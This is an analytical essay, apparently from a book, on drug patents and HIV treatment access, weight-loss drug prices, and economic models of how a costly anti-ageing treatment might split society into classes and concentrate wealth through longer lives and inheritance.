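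Clinics had to change too. Malawi had about a hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so nurses took over most of the work. Later trials confirmed they did it as well as doctors.

### The patent as a piece of capital

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. It is productive capital, like a factory, because it brings its owner an income, but that income comes from keeping competitors away rather than from making things. The owner of a drug patent can charge whatever price brings in the most profit, even if the drug costs almost nothing to make.

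The price of a drug can be far higher than the cost of supplying it. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, has an American list price of more than $28,000 a year. EATG's *IDWeek 2025* reports a study led by the chemist Joseph Fortunak, which estimated that manufacturers could supply two million people for $35 to $46 each per year. The American price is about 700 times as high. Research costs, including trials and failed drugs, explain some of the gap, but who should own the result is a separate question. Yale University held the patent on stavudine, and the US government held the patent on another early HIV drug.

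Gilead licensed its HIV drug lenacapavir to generic manufacturers without waiting for a lawsuit. Its chief executive said it had signed up six of them within two weeks of seeing the trial results and asked for no royalties, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. Generic versions should cost $40 a year in 120 countries from 2027. Gilead had also offered its hepatitis C cure to Egypt at 99% below the American price soon after US approval. This is progress since the 1990s, and perhaps companies have learned from the dispute over HIV drugs.

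But such generosity costs a company little, because hardly anyone in the poorest countries could pay the American price. Middle-income countries do worse. UNAIDS says it is unclear what lenacapavir will cost them, and prices of HIV drugs for patients whose first combination has failed rise steeply with a country's income. Brazil, China, Mexico and Russia are the largest countries where generic makers cannot freely sell many of the standard drugs.

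This is bad news for Joseph, who is poor but lives in a rich country. Companies set their discounts by country, and Vera lives in the same one. A company that offered him the treatment for $40 would have to stop Vera from buying it at that price. It could check people's incomes, but it has no obvious reason to do so unless someone pays it to.

The history also complicates Nozick's case of the medical researcher who sells a new drug only on their own terms. The researcher keeps something they made, but the patent owners asked governments to stop Cipla from making the drug with its own chemicals in its own factory. Nozick accepted patents, provided they expire and do not bind anyone who invents the same thing independently. Cipla was copying, so the exception for independent inventors would not have helped it. On this view, people who died before the patents ran out had no complaint against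 the owners, which is hard to accept unless one already thinks property matters more than early death.

### What happened when donors cut back

HIV treatment stayed cheap in 2025, but there was less money to deliver it. The United States halted most of its foreign aid early in the year, and international funding for HIV fell by 18%, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). Total spending on HIV in poorer countries, including their own governments' money, fell from $18.8 billion to $17.6 billion.

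Treatment held up better than many people feared. The number of people taking the drugs still grew by 2.7%, compared with about 4% a year before, because governments moved money to keep existing patients supplied and some American funding resumed. The damage was greater among people not yet on treatment and among children. CHAI's *HIV Market Impact Memo* (2026) compares 2024 with 2025 in groups of six to ten countries:

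| | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adults on treatment | +0.6% |
| Adults starting treatment | −9% |
| Children on treatment | −11% |
| HIV tests | −12% |
| People starting preventive pills | −42% |

The number of children on HIV treatment has fallen by 26,000 in nine countries. Without prompt diagnosis and treatment, half of all children with HIV die before age two.

These figures probably understate the harm, since an infection missed in 2025 may not kill until the 2030s. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that the UN's news service warned in November that the worst may lie ahead and put the funding gap at $4.3 billion. Under new agreements between the United States and 11 countries, which CHAI examined, American funding falls by 42% to 97% by 2030. In seven of these countries, the extra money that donors expect the government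 to find exceeds the projected growth in its health spending.

Pills are a small part of HIV spending. About 29 million people in developing countries take HIV drugs, and at $35 per person per year that comes to $1 billion, or 6% of what those countries and their donors spend on HIV. Some patients need more expensive drugs, but much of the rest pays for staff, tests, transport and prevention. So even when a treatment costs almost nothing to make, access to it can depend on someone deciding every year to pay for the clinic. Joseph would be just as dependent on continued funding if he needed repeat treatments.

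### Weight-loss drugs in 2026

GLP-1 drugs, a newer group of medicines, show the same gap between cost and price, but most of their early buyers live in rich countries. They imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. The best known is semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (Barber and colleagues, 2024) calculated that a manufacturer could sell a month's supply for less than $5 and still make a profit. Wegovy's American list price has been about $1,350 a month.

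Few Americans pay that much now. Competition from Eli Lilly's tirzepatide has pushed prices down. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays $245 a month under a deal the Trump administration announced in November 2025. A pill version went on sale in January 2026 for $149 a month at the starting dose. About one American adult in eight was taking a GLP-1 drug in late 2025, according to the health policy organisation KFF. But California's insurance scheme for poor people stopped covering the drugs for weight loss in January 2026 because of the cost.

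Novo Nordisk's main patent on semaglutide expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026, and Indian companies began selling copies almost at once, the cheapest for roughly $15 a month. The US patent lasts until about 2032, and Eli Lilly's US patent on tirzepatide lasts until about 2036. Semaglutide may therefore be easier to afford for a poor patient in Mumbai than for one in Los Angeles. Cheap copies still take time to reach people. In December 2025 the World Health Organization expected GLP-1 drugs to reach fewer than a tenth of those who could benefit by 2030.

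### What this means for a treatment for ageing

In an automated economy, a treatment for ageing might cost little more than the energy and materials that go into it. Machines would replace factory workers and could also replace the nurses and drivers whose pay is a large part of the cost of HIV care today. The shortage of doctors that held back treatment in Malawi would disappear. But automation does not abolish patents, so the gap between what the treatment costs to provide and what its owner charges could widen.

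Joseph is 60, so if a company patents the treatment this year and charges $250,000 for it, he has to wait until he is 80 for a cheap copy. A large minority of 60-year-old men die before 80. His savings will run out when he is 68, so he also needs somebody to support him while he waits. Worldwide, a delay like the one for HIV drugs would kill far more people than that one did, since everybody ages. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die in twenty years, although some would die of causes the treatment could not prevent.

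Donors might feel less pressure to pay for life-extension treatments than they did for HIV drugs. HIV is infectious, and UNAIDS notes that people whose treatment has made the virus undetectable cannot pass it to their sexual partners. Paying for a stranger's pills therefore protects other people, possibly including the person who pays. Ageing does not spread, so treating one person does not protect others in this way. Employers also had a reason to help pay for HIV drugs, because they needed their workers alive. Some drug companies offered their African discounts to firms that treated their own staff, and Bristol-Myers Squibb gave one to the diamond company De Beers. A mining company that used machines instead of miners would not have this reason to pay for treatment.

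Most of the money for PEPFAR and the Global Fund came from rich countries, which raise much of their public revenue by taxing workers' pay. Joseph's government would have to raise the money from owners like Vera instead.

India's role depended on who owned the factories. Cipla and Ranbaxy had their own plants and chemists, and they made money when the patent owners' prices fell. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, the same people might own both the patent on a treatment and the factories that could copy it. A government could then cancel the patent and still have nobody willing to make a cheap version. It would need its own factory, as Brazil and Thailand had.

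## A model in which only the rich can buy more life

If a treatment for ageing wears off, people have to keep paying for it, and someone who can afford it once may not be able to afford it again. *Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth* (Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža, 2008) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation. The paper belongs to econophysics, which applies the methods of physics to economic questions.

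Time in the model passes in rounds, each as long as a normal adulthood before old age. Bogojević and colleagues set this length to 30 years when they compare the model with real countries. Each person starts a round with some wealth, *m*, and marries someone equally rich. During the round their wealth grows by a factor *γ*, so if *γ* is 1.5, a person who starts with 4 ends with 6. People who cannot afford the treatment spend this money on their pensions and their children, and then die. People who can afford the treatment always buy it, at price *E*, and start another round in good health. Nobody has a fatal accident, so a person who can pay in every round never dies.

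### Enough to buy once and enough to buy for ever

For a couple who buy the treatment, the paper gives this equation:

2*γm* = 2*E* + *kC* + *km′* + 2*m′*

The left side is what the couple have at the end of the round. They spend it on two treatments and on raising *k* children at a cost of *C* each. They divide the rest equally, so that each child and each parent starts the next round with *m′*. If the couple have no children, *k* is zero, and dividing by two gives

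*m′* = *γm* − *E*

A person can buy the treatment once if *γm* ≥ *E*, so they must start with at least *E*/*γ*. To keep buying it forever, they must also start each round with at least as much as they had at the start of the last. This requires *γm* − *E* ≥ *m*, so they need at least *E*/(*γ* − 1).

In the paper's main example, *γ* is 1.5 and *E* is 3, so the thresholds are 2 and 6. Raising a child costs 1, so the treatment costs as much as raising three children. If Vera starts with 8, she has 12 at the end of the round, pays 3 and starts the next round with 9. She starts the two rounds after that with 10.5 and 12.75. A person who starts with 4 has 3 after the first treatment and 1.5 after the second, which grows to only 2.25, too little for a third. One formula in the paper leaves out people between the two thresholds, as if they had nothing left after paying, but the equation above covers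 them.

The gap between a person's wealth and 6 grows by half in every round. Vera starts 2 above 6 and is soon 6.75 above, while the person with 4 starts 2 below and falls further behind. Someone who starts with 5.9 can buy ten treatments, which add about 300 years, before running out of money, while someone who starts with 6 never runs out.

### Two classes, and when a family can move between them

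Bogojević and colleagues call the people above the second threshold immortals and everyone else mortals. In this example the two groups never mix. Suppose the person who fell to 1.5 has a spouse with the same amount. By the end of the round the couple have 4.5. They keep 1.5 for their pensions and spend 1 raising one child, who inherits the remaining 2. The child spends all of it on one treatment and dies childless at the end of the next round.

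The immortals have no children, because the model lets people have a child only if the child will start with at least as much as they did, and immortals can never meet that condition when *γ* is 1.5 or less. Mortal couples have at most one child, so their number roughly halves each generation. Eventually only the original rich are left, and no newcomers join them.

When growth is faster, families can move up, and a slightly poorer couple's family can do much better than a richer one's. In a second example *γ* is 2, the treatment still costs 3, raising a child costs 2 and there are no pensions. The thresholds are now 1.5 and 3. Parents with 1.4 each cannot afford the treatment, but together they end the round with 5.6, spend 2 on raising an only child and leave that child 3.6, enough to buy the treatment for ever. Parents with 1.6 each buy the treatment, have 0.2 each left and die childless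 one round later.

Bogojević and colleagues simulated this society starting with a bell-shaped distribution of wealth, which developed two peaks, one for each class. They point out that highly segregated societies, where the rich live much longer than the poor, already have wealth distributions like this.

With no pensions, a mortal family can move up only if *γ* is above about 1.62. To do so, a couple who just miss the price must leave one child enough to pass the second threshold. A higher price helps, because a couple who just miss it are then richer. But if the price is too high, they can afford a second child, and the inheritance is split. When *γ* is below about 1.62, no price is both high enough to get the child past the threshold and low enough to keep the couple to one child.

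Based on their growth between 1960 and 2000, the United States, Britain, India and eight other countries were above that limit. But the calculation assumes no pensions, and all eleven countries have them. If couples in the second example kept half their starting wealth as pensions, the child of a couple whose wealth fell just short of the price would inherit at most 2.5, and no family could go from below the price to above it in one generation.

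Bogojević and colleagues also report that at realistic growth rates the population generally settles at a stable size, so longer lives need not cause a population explosion. Their equation supports this when *γ* is 1.5, since the immortals neither die nor have children. At faster growth, it does not support lasting stability. When *γ* is 2, a couple with at least 8 each can raise one child in every round without anyone starting the next round poorer, so the number of such people grows by half every 30 years. The population can look stable for a few generations only because the mortals are dying out.

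### The price that suits the seller

The model includes a seller who has already recovered the cost of research and can make the treatment for almost nothing. In the second example, wealth follows a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and profit is highest at a price of about 3, or 1.5 times the cost of raising a child. Some mortal families can move up at that price. Bogojević and colleagues conclude that the most profitable price would also ease tension between the classes.

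I would not take much comfort from this, because a price that lets a few poor families move up can still be far too high for most people. At a price of 3, about 69% of the people in this society can buy the treatment once, but only about 16% start with enough to buy it for ever. At a price of 1, the threshold for buying it for ever falls to 1, and about 84% start above it.

The result also depends on the bell curve, which puts most people near the average. In *An Economic Justification for Open Access to Essential Medicine Patents*, Flynn, Hollis and Palmedo (2009) calculated the price that would earn a monopoly seller the most from an HIV drug if patients would pay up to 5% of their income. In South Africa, where the richest tenth received 58% of all income, that price was $1,481 a year, which only the richest tenth could pay. A price that everyone could pay, $18, would bring in about an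 eighth as much. In Norway the most profitable price was almost the same, $1,468, but 80% of patients could afford it.

Economic growth alone does not remove the problem. Pogge (2023) argues in *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality* that a seller with no competitors raises the price as buyers grow richer, so patents would still exclude the poorest even if every income doubled or quadrupled.

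Consider again an economy of 1,000 people who share $100 million a year in the proportions of American household wealth, and suppose each will spend up to half their income on the treatment:

| Price set for | Yearly price | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The richest 10 people | $1,625,000 | $16.3 million |
| The richest 100 | $202,000 | $20.2 million |
| The richest 500 | $36,000 | $18.0 million |
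| Everyone | $2,300 | $2.3 million |

The seller does best by charging $202,000, and 900 people go without.

The price could be much lower. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* notes that most of the leading drugs that have lengthened the lives of rodents are not very expensive. Both thresholds fall in proportion to the price, so if the treatment cost 0.03 instead of 3, people with only 0.06 could buy it forever.

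### What the model assumes about people

The economists Gallegatti, Keen and colleagues had already complained, in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), that physicists often overlook existing economics and build models in which people exchange wealth but never produce any. Wealth does grow in the model of Bogojević and colleagues, but nothing explains why. The model has no wages separate from wealth, so a person who inherits nothing earns nothing. This was a poor description of Europe in 2008, but it is closer to an economy in which machines do the work and only owners have an income.

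The model also assumes that everyone who can afford the treatment buys it, even if it takes all their money, so it leaves out Davis's Will-nots. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2013 whether they would want treatments that let them live to at least 120, 38% said yes and 56% said no. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports that 42% of 1,000 American adults would take an approved daily pill that reprogrammed their cells. People might answer differently once they were old and the treatment was real. Still, a person with 4 who declines the treatment has 6 to live on or leave to their children, and one who accepts has 3, so the model probably exaggerates how many people would spend themselves into poverty.

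Marriage between people of similar wealth keeps the classes apart. If Vera, with 8, married someone with 2 and they pooled their money, each would have 5, and both would run out of money after four treatments. If she had 10 and her spouse had 4, each would have 7, and both could keep buying treatments for ever. Using Norwegian data, Fagereng, Guiso and Pistaferri found in *Marriage, Assortative Mating and Wealth Inequality* that people tend to marry others with similar wealth and similar returns on it. Even so, marriage makes wealth less unequal than it would be if everyone stayed single.

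Who lives longer also depends on access to effective care, not only on money. Frankovic and Kuhn (2019), in *Access to health care, medical progress and the emergence of the longevity gap*, fitted a much more detailed model to American data from 1960 to 2015. Over that time, the gap in life expectancy between the better-paid half of earners and the rest widened by about 2.1 years. They attribute about 57% of the increase to the better-paid half's greater ability to get and use the most effective care, and 19% to the faster growth in that half's earnings. The ability to get and use care matters less for a single injection than for a treatment that needs regular tests and visits.

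The assumption that matters most for Vera and Joseph is that everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used 12 years of Norwegian tax records to show that richer people earn higher returns, with a gap of 18 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of wealth, or 10 points after tax. The differences tended to persist over time, and parents' returns were correlated with their children's.

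The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds a similar pattern worldwide. Since the 1990s, the wealth of people with more than $100 million has grown by about 8% a year, nearly twice the rate for the poorer half of the world. Over a 30-year round, 8% a year multiplies wealth by 10 and 4% multiplies it by 3.2. If the treatment costs 3, the wealth needed to keep buying it forever is about 0.33 for the very rich and 1.3 for the poor.

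### An extension: people whose savings do not grow

The poorer half's wealth has grown, but probably partly because people saved from their wages. Suppose, going beyond the 2008 paper, that wages have stopped. Owners still have a *γ* of 1.5, but people without capital spend whatever their savings earn, or more, so their *γ* is 1 or less. The price is still 3:

| *γ* | Needed to buy once | Needed to buy for ever |
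|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | No amount is enough |

A person can keep buying treatments for ever only if their wealth grows by at least *E* in each round. If *γ* is 1 or less, wealth does not grow, so the second threshold has no finite value. A person with 30 whose savings do not grow can buy ten treatments and is then left with nothing, while Vera, with 8, can buy them for ever. Joseph is worse off than either. His savings will run out in eight years, so his *γ* is effectively zero and he cannot buy even one treatment at the end of a round.

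### What a public subsidy changes

Suppose the state pays the full price for everyone in every round. The term −*E* disappears, and *m′* = *γm*. Nobody dies because they can't afford treatment, and a person with 4 and a *γ* of 1 keeps the 4. But Vera gets the subsidy too, so after three rounds she has 27 instead of 12.75. Universal treatment therefore speeds up her accumulation unless she pays for it through taxes.

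Suppose Vera pays for her own treatment and one other person's. She then needs 12 to keep paying indefinitely, because 12 grows to 18 each round and two treatments cost 6. With only 8, she could pay for both of them for two rounds but not for a third. If owners hold all the wealth and are taxed to pay for everyone's treatment, the society can afford this forever as long as its total wealth is at least 6 per person, however few people own it. This assumes that the tax does not slow growth.

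A subsidy only for people who cannot pay would reach some people too late. A person with savings of 5 and a *γ* of 1.5 can afford the treatment now, so they would get no help until they had bought four treatments and had less than 1 left. To prevent this, the state would have to help everyone below the second threshold, which includes everyone whose savings do not grow.

A subsidy of *E* would also still leave Joseph without money for food or rent.

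The state could give people capital instead of paying for each treatment. A grant of 6, invested at the owners' rate of return, grows to 9 in one round, which pays for a treatment and leaves 6 for the next round. The grant costs as much as two rounds of subsidy and never needs renewing, provided the recipient gets the same rate of return as Vera and does not need the money for living expenses. If living expenses for a round equaled the price of a treatment, the grant would have to be 12.

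## What happens to wealth when owners stop dying

Suppose the state pays for everybody's treatment, so that Vera and Joseph can both expect to live to about 185. Vera will then hold her shares for 125 years instead of 25. If she died without the treatment, the state might tax her estate, her heirs would divide it, a charity might get some of it, and an heir might waste their share. The effect of longer lives on the concentration of wealth depends on how much wealth these events disperse now.

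### What death takes from a large fortune

Vera's $10 million is below the $15 million at which the American estate tax begins. If she died in 25 years with $21 million, her heirs would owe 40% of the $6 million above that line, or about $2.4 million. That is 11% of the estate, and four years of growth at 3% would replace it. Estates that owe the tax in 2026 will pay an average of 14.1% of their value, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Federal Estate Tax*. Only 3,900 estates owe anything, according to Rouse's *Who Would Be Affected By A Decrease In The Estate Tax Exemption?*, compared with almost 100,000 if Congress returned to the 2001 rules.

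The largest fortunes lose even less. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns for 2010 to 2020. Members who died while married paid 0.8% of their wealth in estate tax, because a surviving spouse inherits tax-free, while those who died single paid 7%. When an estate did owe tax, its declared value averaged about 30% of the Forbes estimate. Few members die in a given year, so estate and gift taxes took 0.03 to 0.04% of the group's wealth annually. At that rate, these taxes would take more than 500 years to collect a fifth of a fortune.

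The same people gave about 0.6% of their wealth to charity each year, at least 15 times as much as they paid in those taxes. People can give money away while they are alive, though, and an owner with centuries ahead might give for longer or might keep putting it off.

Rich Americans already keep their fortunes longer than they used to. On average, people on Bridgman's list for 1900 were 55.7 years old and died at 73. Those on the 1985 list were 60.5 and died at 83.5, so the time between the list and death grew from about 17 years to 23. The share of American household wealth held by the top 400 rose from 0.9% in 1982 to 4.1% in 2025, but longer lives can explain little of that rise. If a fortune grows one percentage point faster than average wealth each year, six more years make it only about 6% larger relative to the average, whereas the top 400's share more than quadrupled.

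How much division among heirs slows the concentration of wealth depends on whom the rich marry and how many children they have. Two parents with $10 million each and two children leave each child $10 million. Each child would inherit less only if the couple had more children or one parent were poorer. Norwegian records show that people tend to marry others of similar wealth. Families are also getting smaller. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Inheritances and inequality within generations* (2020) projects that English people born in the 1980s will inherit more than those born in the 1960s, partly because they have fewer siblings to share with.

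### What heirs do with the money

Inheritance can narrow inequality when people receive it and widen it later. *Inheritance and wealth inequality* (Elinder, Erixon and Waldenström, 2018) used Swedish population registers to compare heirs' wealth with what it would have been without the inheritance. Inheritances reduced the Gini coefficient, by 5 to 10% in an earlier version of the study, but widened the gaps in kronor. Suppose a woman with a million kronor inherits 500,000 and a man with 20,000 inherits 100,000. She goes from having 50 times as much as he does to 12.5 times as much, but the gap between them grows from 980,000 to 1,380,000. Heirs also do not inherit debts, which helps those with the least wealth.

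In *The influence of inheritances on wealth inequality in rich countries*, Morelli, Nolan and colleagues (2025) studied five European countries and the United States. They found that a small increase in the number of people who inherit generally made wealth less unequal, but an increase in the number receiving one of the largest 5% or so of inheritances made it more unequal.

The narrowing does not last either. Nekoei and Seim (2021), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, compared similar Swedes born in the same year who lost a parent at different ages. The average heir used up the inheritance within ten years, about 70% through extra spending and 30% through working less. Wealthy heirs also spent more and worked less, but they kept the inheritance nearly intact because they earned higher returns on it. Within a decade, inheritances had made wealth more unequal.

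Death therefore disperses modest fortunes but leaves most large ones intact. If parents stopped dying, ordinary heirs would not receive money that they would soon have spent, and rich families would keep roughly what they would have kept anyway. But the Swedish heirs also had wages and pensions to live on. In Joseph's economy, a modest inheritance might be the only capital a person ever received, and heirs would probably spend it faster than the Swedish heirs did.

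People already wait longer to inherit than they used to. French heirs are now about 50 on average, compared with 30 at the start of the 20th century, according to the French Council of Economic Analysis' *Rethinking Inheritance* (2021). In England, the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects people born in the 1960s to be 58 on average when their last surviving parent dies, and those born in the 1980s to be 64. Even so, inherited wealth has risen from 35% of all French wealth in the early 1970s to 60%. Parents partly shorten the wait by giving money away while they are alive. Such gifts have grown from just over a tenth of French transfers around 1900 to almost half now.

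With the treatment, heirs could wait far longer to inherit. If Vera has a 30-year-old daughter, the daughter would inherit at 55 without the treatment and at 155 with it.

### Jones's formula for concentration at the top

No owner has lived for 200 or 1,000 years, so we need a model to estimate how far the wealth of such owners would outgrow other people's. The economist Charles Jones built a simple one in *Pareto and Piketty* (2014), a response to Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates when the return on capital, *r*, exceeds economic growth, *g*.

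Fortunes at the top roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people with at least a given amount of wealth falls by the same proportion each time that amount doubles. A single number, *η*, measures how concentrated the wealth is. The richest *p*% hold a share of (100/*p*)^(*η* − 1), so the top 1% hold 10% of all wealth if *η* is 0.5 and nearly all of it as *η* approaches 1.

To derive *η*, start with one owner. Each year the owner's wealth earns a return *r*, a wealth tax takes *τ*, and the owner spends a fraction *α*, so the wealth grows at *r* − *τ* − *α*. Average wealth per person grows at *g*. Relative to the average, the owner's wealth therefore grows at

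*μ* = *r* − *g* − *τ* − *α*

An owner pulls further ahead the longer this goes on. In the model, everyone has the same chance *d* of dying in any year, whatever their age, and the population grows at a rate *n*. Births must replace the dead and supply the growth, so newborns are a fraction *n* + *d* of the population each year. The share of people older than *x* is then e^(−(*n* + *d*)*x*).

Jones also assumes that newborns share the wealth of the dead equally, so a person's wealth depends only on their age. Someone aged *x* has e^(*μx*) times as much as a newborn, and reaches *w* times as much at age ln(*w*)/*μ*. Putting that age into the age distribution gives the share of people who are at least *w* times as rich as a newborn:

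*w*^(−(*n* + *d*)/*μ*)

This is a Pareto distribution, and *η* is the inverse of the exponent without its minus sign:

*η* = (*r* − *g* − *τ* − *α*)/(*n* + *d*)

If *μ*, *n* and *d* are all 1%, *η* is 0.5 and a person's wealth doubles relative to a newborn's about every 70 years. A quarter of people are older than that and so at least twice as rich as a newborn, and a sixteenth are at least four times as rich.

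Longer lives raise *η* in two ways. A lower death rate, *d*, shrinks the denominator, which reflects the longer time people have to accumulate wealth. It also raises the numerator, because people who expect to live longer spend a smaller share of their wealth each year. In the model, that share, *α*, equals *d* plus a measure of impatience.

Suppose the return on wealth is 5%, impatience is 1%, growth is 1.75%, population growth is 1% and there is no wealth tax. With a mean life of 80 years, the death rate *d* is 1.25%, the share of wealth consumed each year *α* is 2.25%, and the measure of wealth inequality *η* is 0.44. If the mean life rises to 200 years and the other assumptions stay the same, *η* rises to 1.17. The calculated share of the top 1% would then be more than 200% of all wealth, which is impossible.

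The mistake is to keep *g* fixed while everyone saves more. Nothing leaves the economy when an owner dies, because newborns get it all. Total wealth therefore grows at *r* − *τ* − *α*, and wealth per person grows more slowly by *n*:

*g* = *r* − *τ* − *α* − *n*

Rearranged, this means that *r* − *g* − *τ* − *α* always equals *n*, and the formula becomes

*η* = *n*/(*n* + *d*)

In the example, growth rises from 1.75% to 2.5%. If the only asset were a fixed amount of land, the return would fall instead, and *η* would be the same. Returns may stay high in an economy where machines do the work, as Trammell and Patel expect, but in this model high returns raise average wealth along with the owner's.

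The table uses population growth of 1% a year. The share for the top 1% comes from Jones's rule, and the newborn's stake is *d*/(*n* + *d*).

| Mean life | *η* | Top 1%'s share of wealth | Newborn's stake, compared with average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 0.44 | 7.7% | 56% |
| 200 years | 0.67 | 21.5% | 33% |
| 1,000 years | 0.91 | 65.8% | 9% |

These are long-run figures. In this model the richest 1% are the oldest 1%, and with a mean life of 1,000 years they are all over about 420 years old, so the concentration would take centuries to build up after the treatment arrived.

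### How well the formula fits

Jones's simple model fits today's world badly. With a mean life of 80 years, the top 1% hold under 8% of wealth in the model, but the richest 1% of American households hold 32.5%. To match that figure, owners in the model would have to live about 310 years on average. Most of today's concentration must come from things the simple model leaves out, such as founders who make a fortune in one lifetime and investors who have a run of good luck.

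Two assumptions that look unrealistic now would suit a society with life-extension treatment and full automation. The first is that a person of 90 is no more likely to die than a person of 20, which would be closer to the truth if people died mostly of accidents. The second is that nobody earns a wage, which makes a person's starting wealth matter far more.

The model overstates how well people like Joseph would do, though, because it assumes that everyone spends a fixed fraction of their wealth and so never runs out. If his eight years of savings come to $240,000, he would have $3,600 a year to live on at the 1.5% spending rate that corresponds to a mean life of 200 years.

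The result also depends heavily on population growth. If *n* is zero, *η* is zero however long people live, because each newborn inherits the average wealth and everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate as the average, even if *r* is well above *g*. If Davis's limit on births cut population growth to 0.1% a year, then with a mean life of 1,000 years the top 1% would hold 10% of wealth instead of 66%.

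A stable population produces equality in the model only because all the wealth of the dead goes to newborns in equal shares. Marcel de la Fonteijne, a Dutch economic researcher, points out in *Jones on Piketty's r>g* (2015) that this amounts to a 100% inheritance tax. Real inheritance taxes, he says, typically take between nothing and 20%, and governments spend the money on things like roads and schools. He also objects to the way Jones subtracts average growth from an individual's growth, though he reaches the same formula by another route.

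De la Fonteijne's route makes the role of inheritance easier to see. As long as everybody's wealth grows at the same rate, *η* is 1 minus the newborn's stake as a fraction of average wealth. If newborns receive only a fraction *γ* of what the dead leave, then

*η* = 1 − *γd*/(*n* + *d*)

If only half of each estate reaches newborns, the top 1% hold 28% of wealth when the mean lifespan is 80 years, 46% when it is 200 and 81% when it is 1,000. Inequality also no longer disappears when the population stops growing. In that case, with a quarter of each estate shared out, de la Fonteijne gets a Gini coefficient of 0.6.

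He also simulated inheritance taxes below 100%. When the revenue was not redistributed, wealth drifted towards the greatest possible inequality. When the state shared all the revenue equally and the population was stable, wealth drifted towards equality. Both changes were very slow when the tax was low, so some simulations covered thousands of years.

The effect of a wealth tax also depends on how the state uses the revenue. In Jones's model, the tax does not change *η* if the state spends the revenue on public services, because growth or returns adjust to offset it. If the state instead pays the revenue back to everyone in equal amounts, *η* at the very top becomes (*n* − *τ*)/(*n* + *d*). With population growth of 1% and a mean life of 1,000 years, a tax of 0.5% a year then lowers *η* from 0.91 to 0.45, about the value for an 80-year life without the tax.

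### Bequests nobody planned

In Jones's model, newborns live on what the dead leave, so it matters why people leave bequests. Economists call a bequest accidental if it happens only because the owner died early, as when someone saves for old age and dies at 50. The usual view in public finance is that the state should take all of an accidental bequest, since the owner never planned to leave so much.

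If the treatment stopped people ageing, most bequests would be accidental. People would die at unpredictable ages, with no final decade in which to spend their savings or settle their affairs, and their wealth would still be invested for the centuries they expected to have. With a constant death rate and a mean lifespan of 200 years, one person in ten would die by age 21 and one in ten would live past 460.

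*Premature deaths, accidental bequests and fairness* (Fleurbaey, Leroux and colleagues, 2022) questions the usual case for taxing accidental bequests, out of concern for people who die young. In its model, people work when young, have one child whose inheritance they care about, and may or may not live to be old. If the aim is the greatest total welfare, the state should take all accidental bequests. If priority goes to the people who end up worst off, the state should instead add to these bequests, because a larger gift to their children is one of the few ways left to compensate people for an early death. If the state can tax only whole estates, at a rate that depends on age at death, that rate should be higher for people who die older.

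That schedule would suit a long-lived society. The state would take little from the estate of someone who died at 30 and most from the estate of someone who died at 460, who had lived longer and had more time to accumulate wealth.

But when Fleurbaey and colleagues extend the model over several generations, there is again a case for the 100% tax. Accidental bequests give some young people a better start than others, and some of those who get nothing will also die early. The state would do better to tax savings, so that people consume more while young and anyone who dies early has missed less. Jones's assumption that newborns share all the wealth of the dead therefore resembles a policy that some economists defend as fair, though no country has it.

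Private markets could have the opposite effect. An annuity pays its owner a higher income for life, and in return the insurer keeps the capital when the owner dies. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that perfect annuity markets would abolish accidental bequests and so give every young person the same start, which is fair in their model because the young earn wages. Without wages, every young person whose parents gave them nothing would start with nothing and stay there. The wealth of owners who died would go to owners who were still alive, the newborn's stake in de la Fonteijne's formula would be zero, and *η* would reach 1. Few people buy annuities now, but they would appeal more to someone who might live to 460 and had to make their money last.

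### A family that behaves like one immortal owner

Inheritance can also pass on a fortune undivided. Suppose Vera and a neighbour start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, but hers grows at 10% a year and the neighbour's at 9%. She has about twice as much after 80 years, since (1.10/1.09)^80 is about 2.1, and about 96 times as much after 500 years.

Now suppose that neither Vera nor her neighbour takes the treatment. Each leaves everything to one child, who pays no tax, invests just as well and does the same in turn. After 500 years Vera's descendant has 96 times as much as the neighbour's. A fortune passed on this way grows as it would under one immortal owner, so life extension adds nothing to it. Life extension increases a fortune only when death would have interrupted its growth, for example through inheritance tax, division among several heirs or worse investing.

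Estate tax does little to interrupt the growth of the largest fortunes. Losing the person who earned the high return may matter much more. If Vera's heirs all earn 9%, her family will always have about twice the neighbour's wealth. If each heir instead keeps half of the previous owner's advantage, growth falls to 9.5%, then 9.25% and so on every 80 years, and the family has about four times the neighbour's wealth after 500 years. An immortal Vera who kept earning 10% would have 96 times the neighbour's wealth by then.

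The evidence on returns does not settle which case is closer to the truth. The Norwegian and Swedish records both suggest that some of the advantage passes to heirs. How much probably depends on its source. If Vera does well because she is an unusually good judge of companies, the treatment lets her keep using that judgement to manage her money. If she does well because rich people can hire good managers and buy into private companies, her heirs can do the same.

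It is also doubtful that anyone could earn an extra percentage point for 500 years, because companies fail and rivals replace them. In a related model of top incomes that Jones built with Jihee Kim, the "death rate" is the rate at which one entrepreneur displaces another, which no medicine would lower. The treatment would not protect a founder whose wealth was all in one company, so it would do more for an owner like Vera, who holds shares in many.

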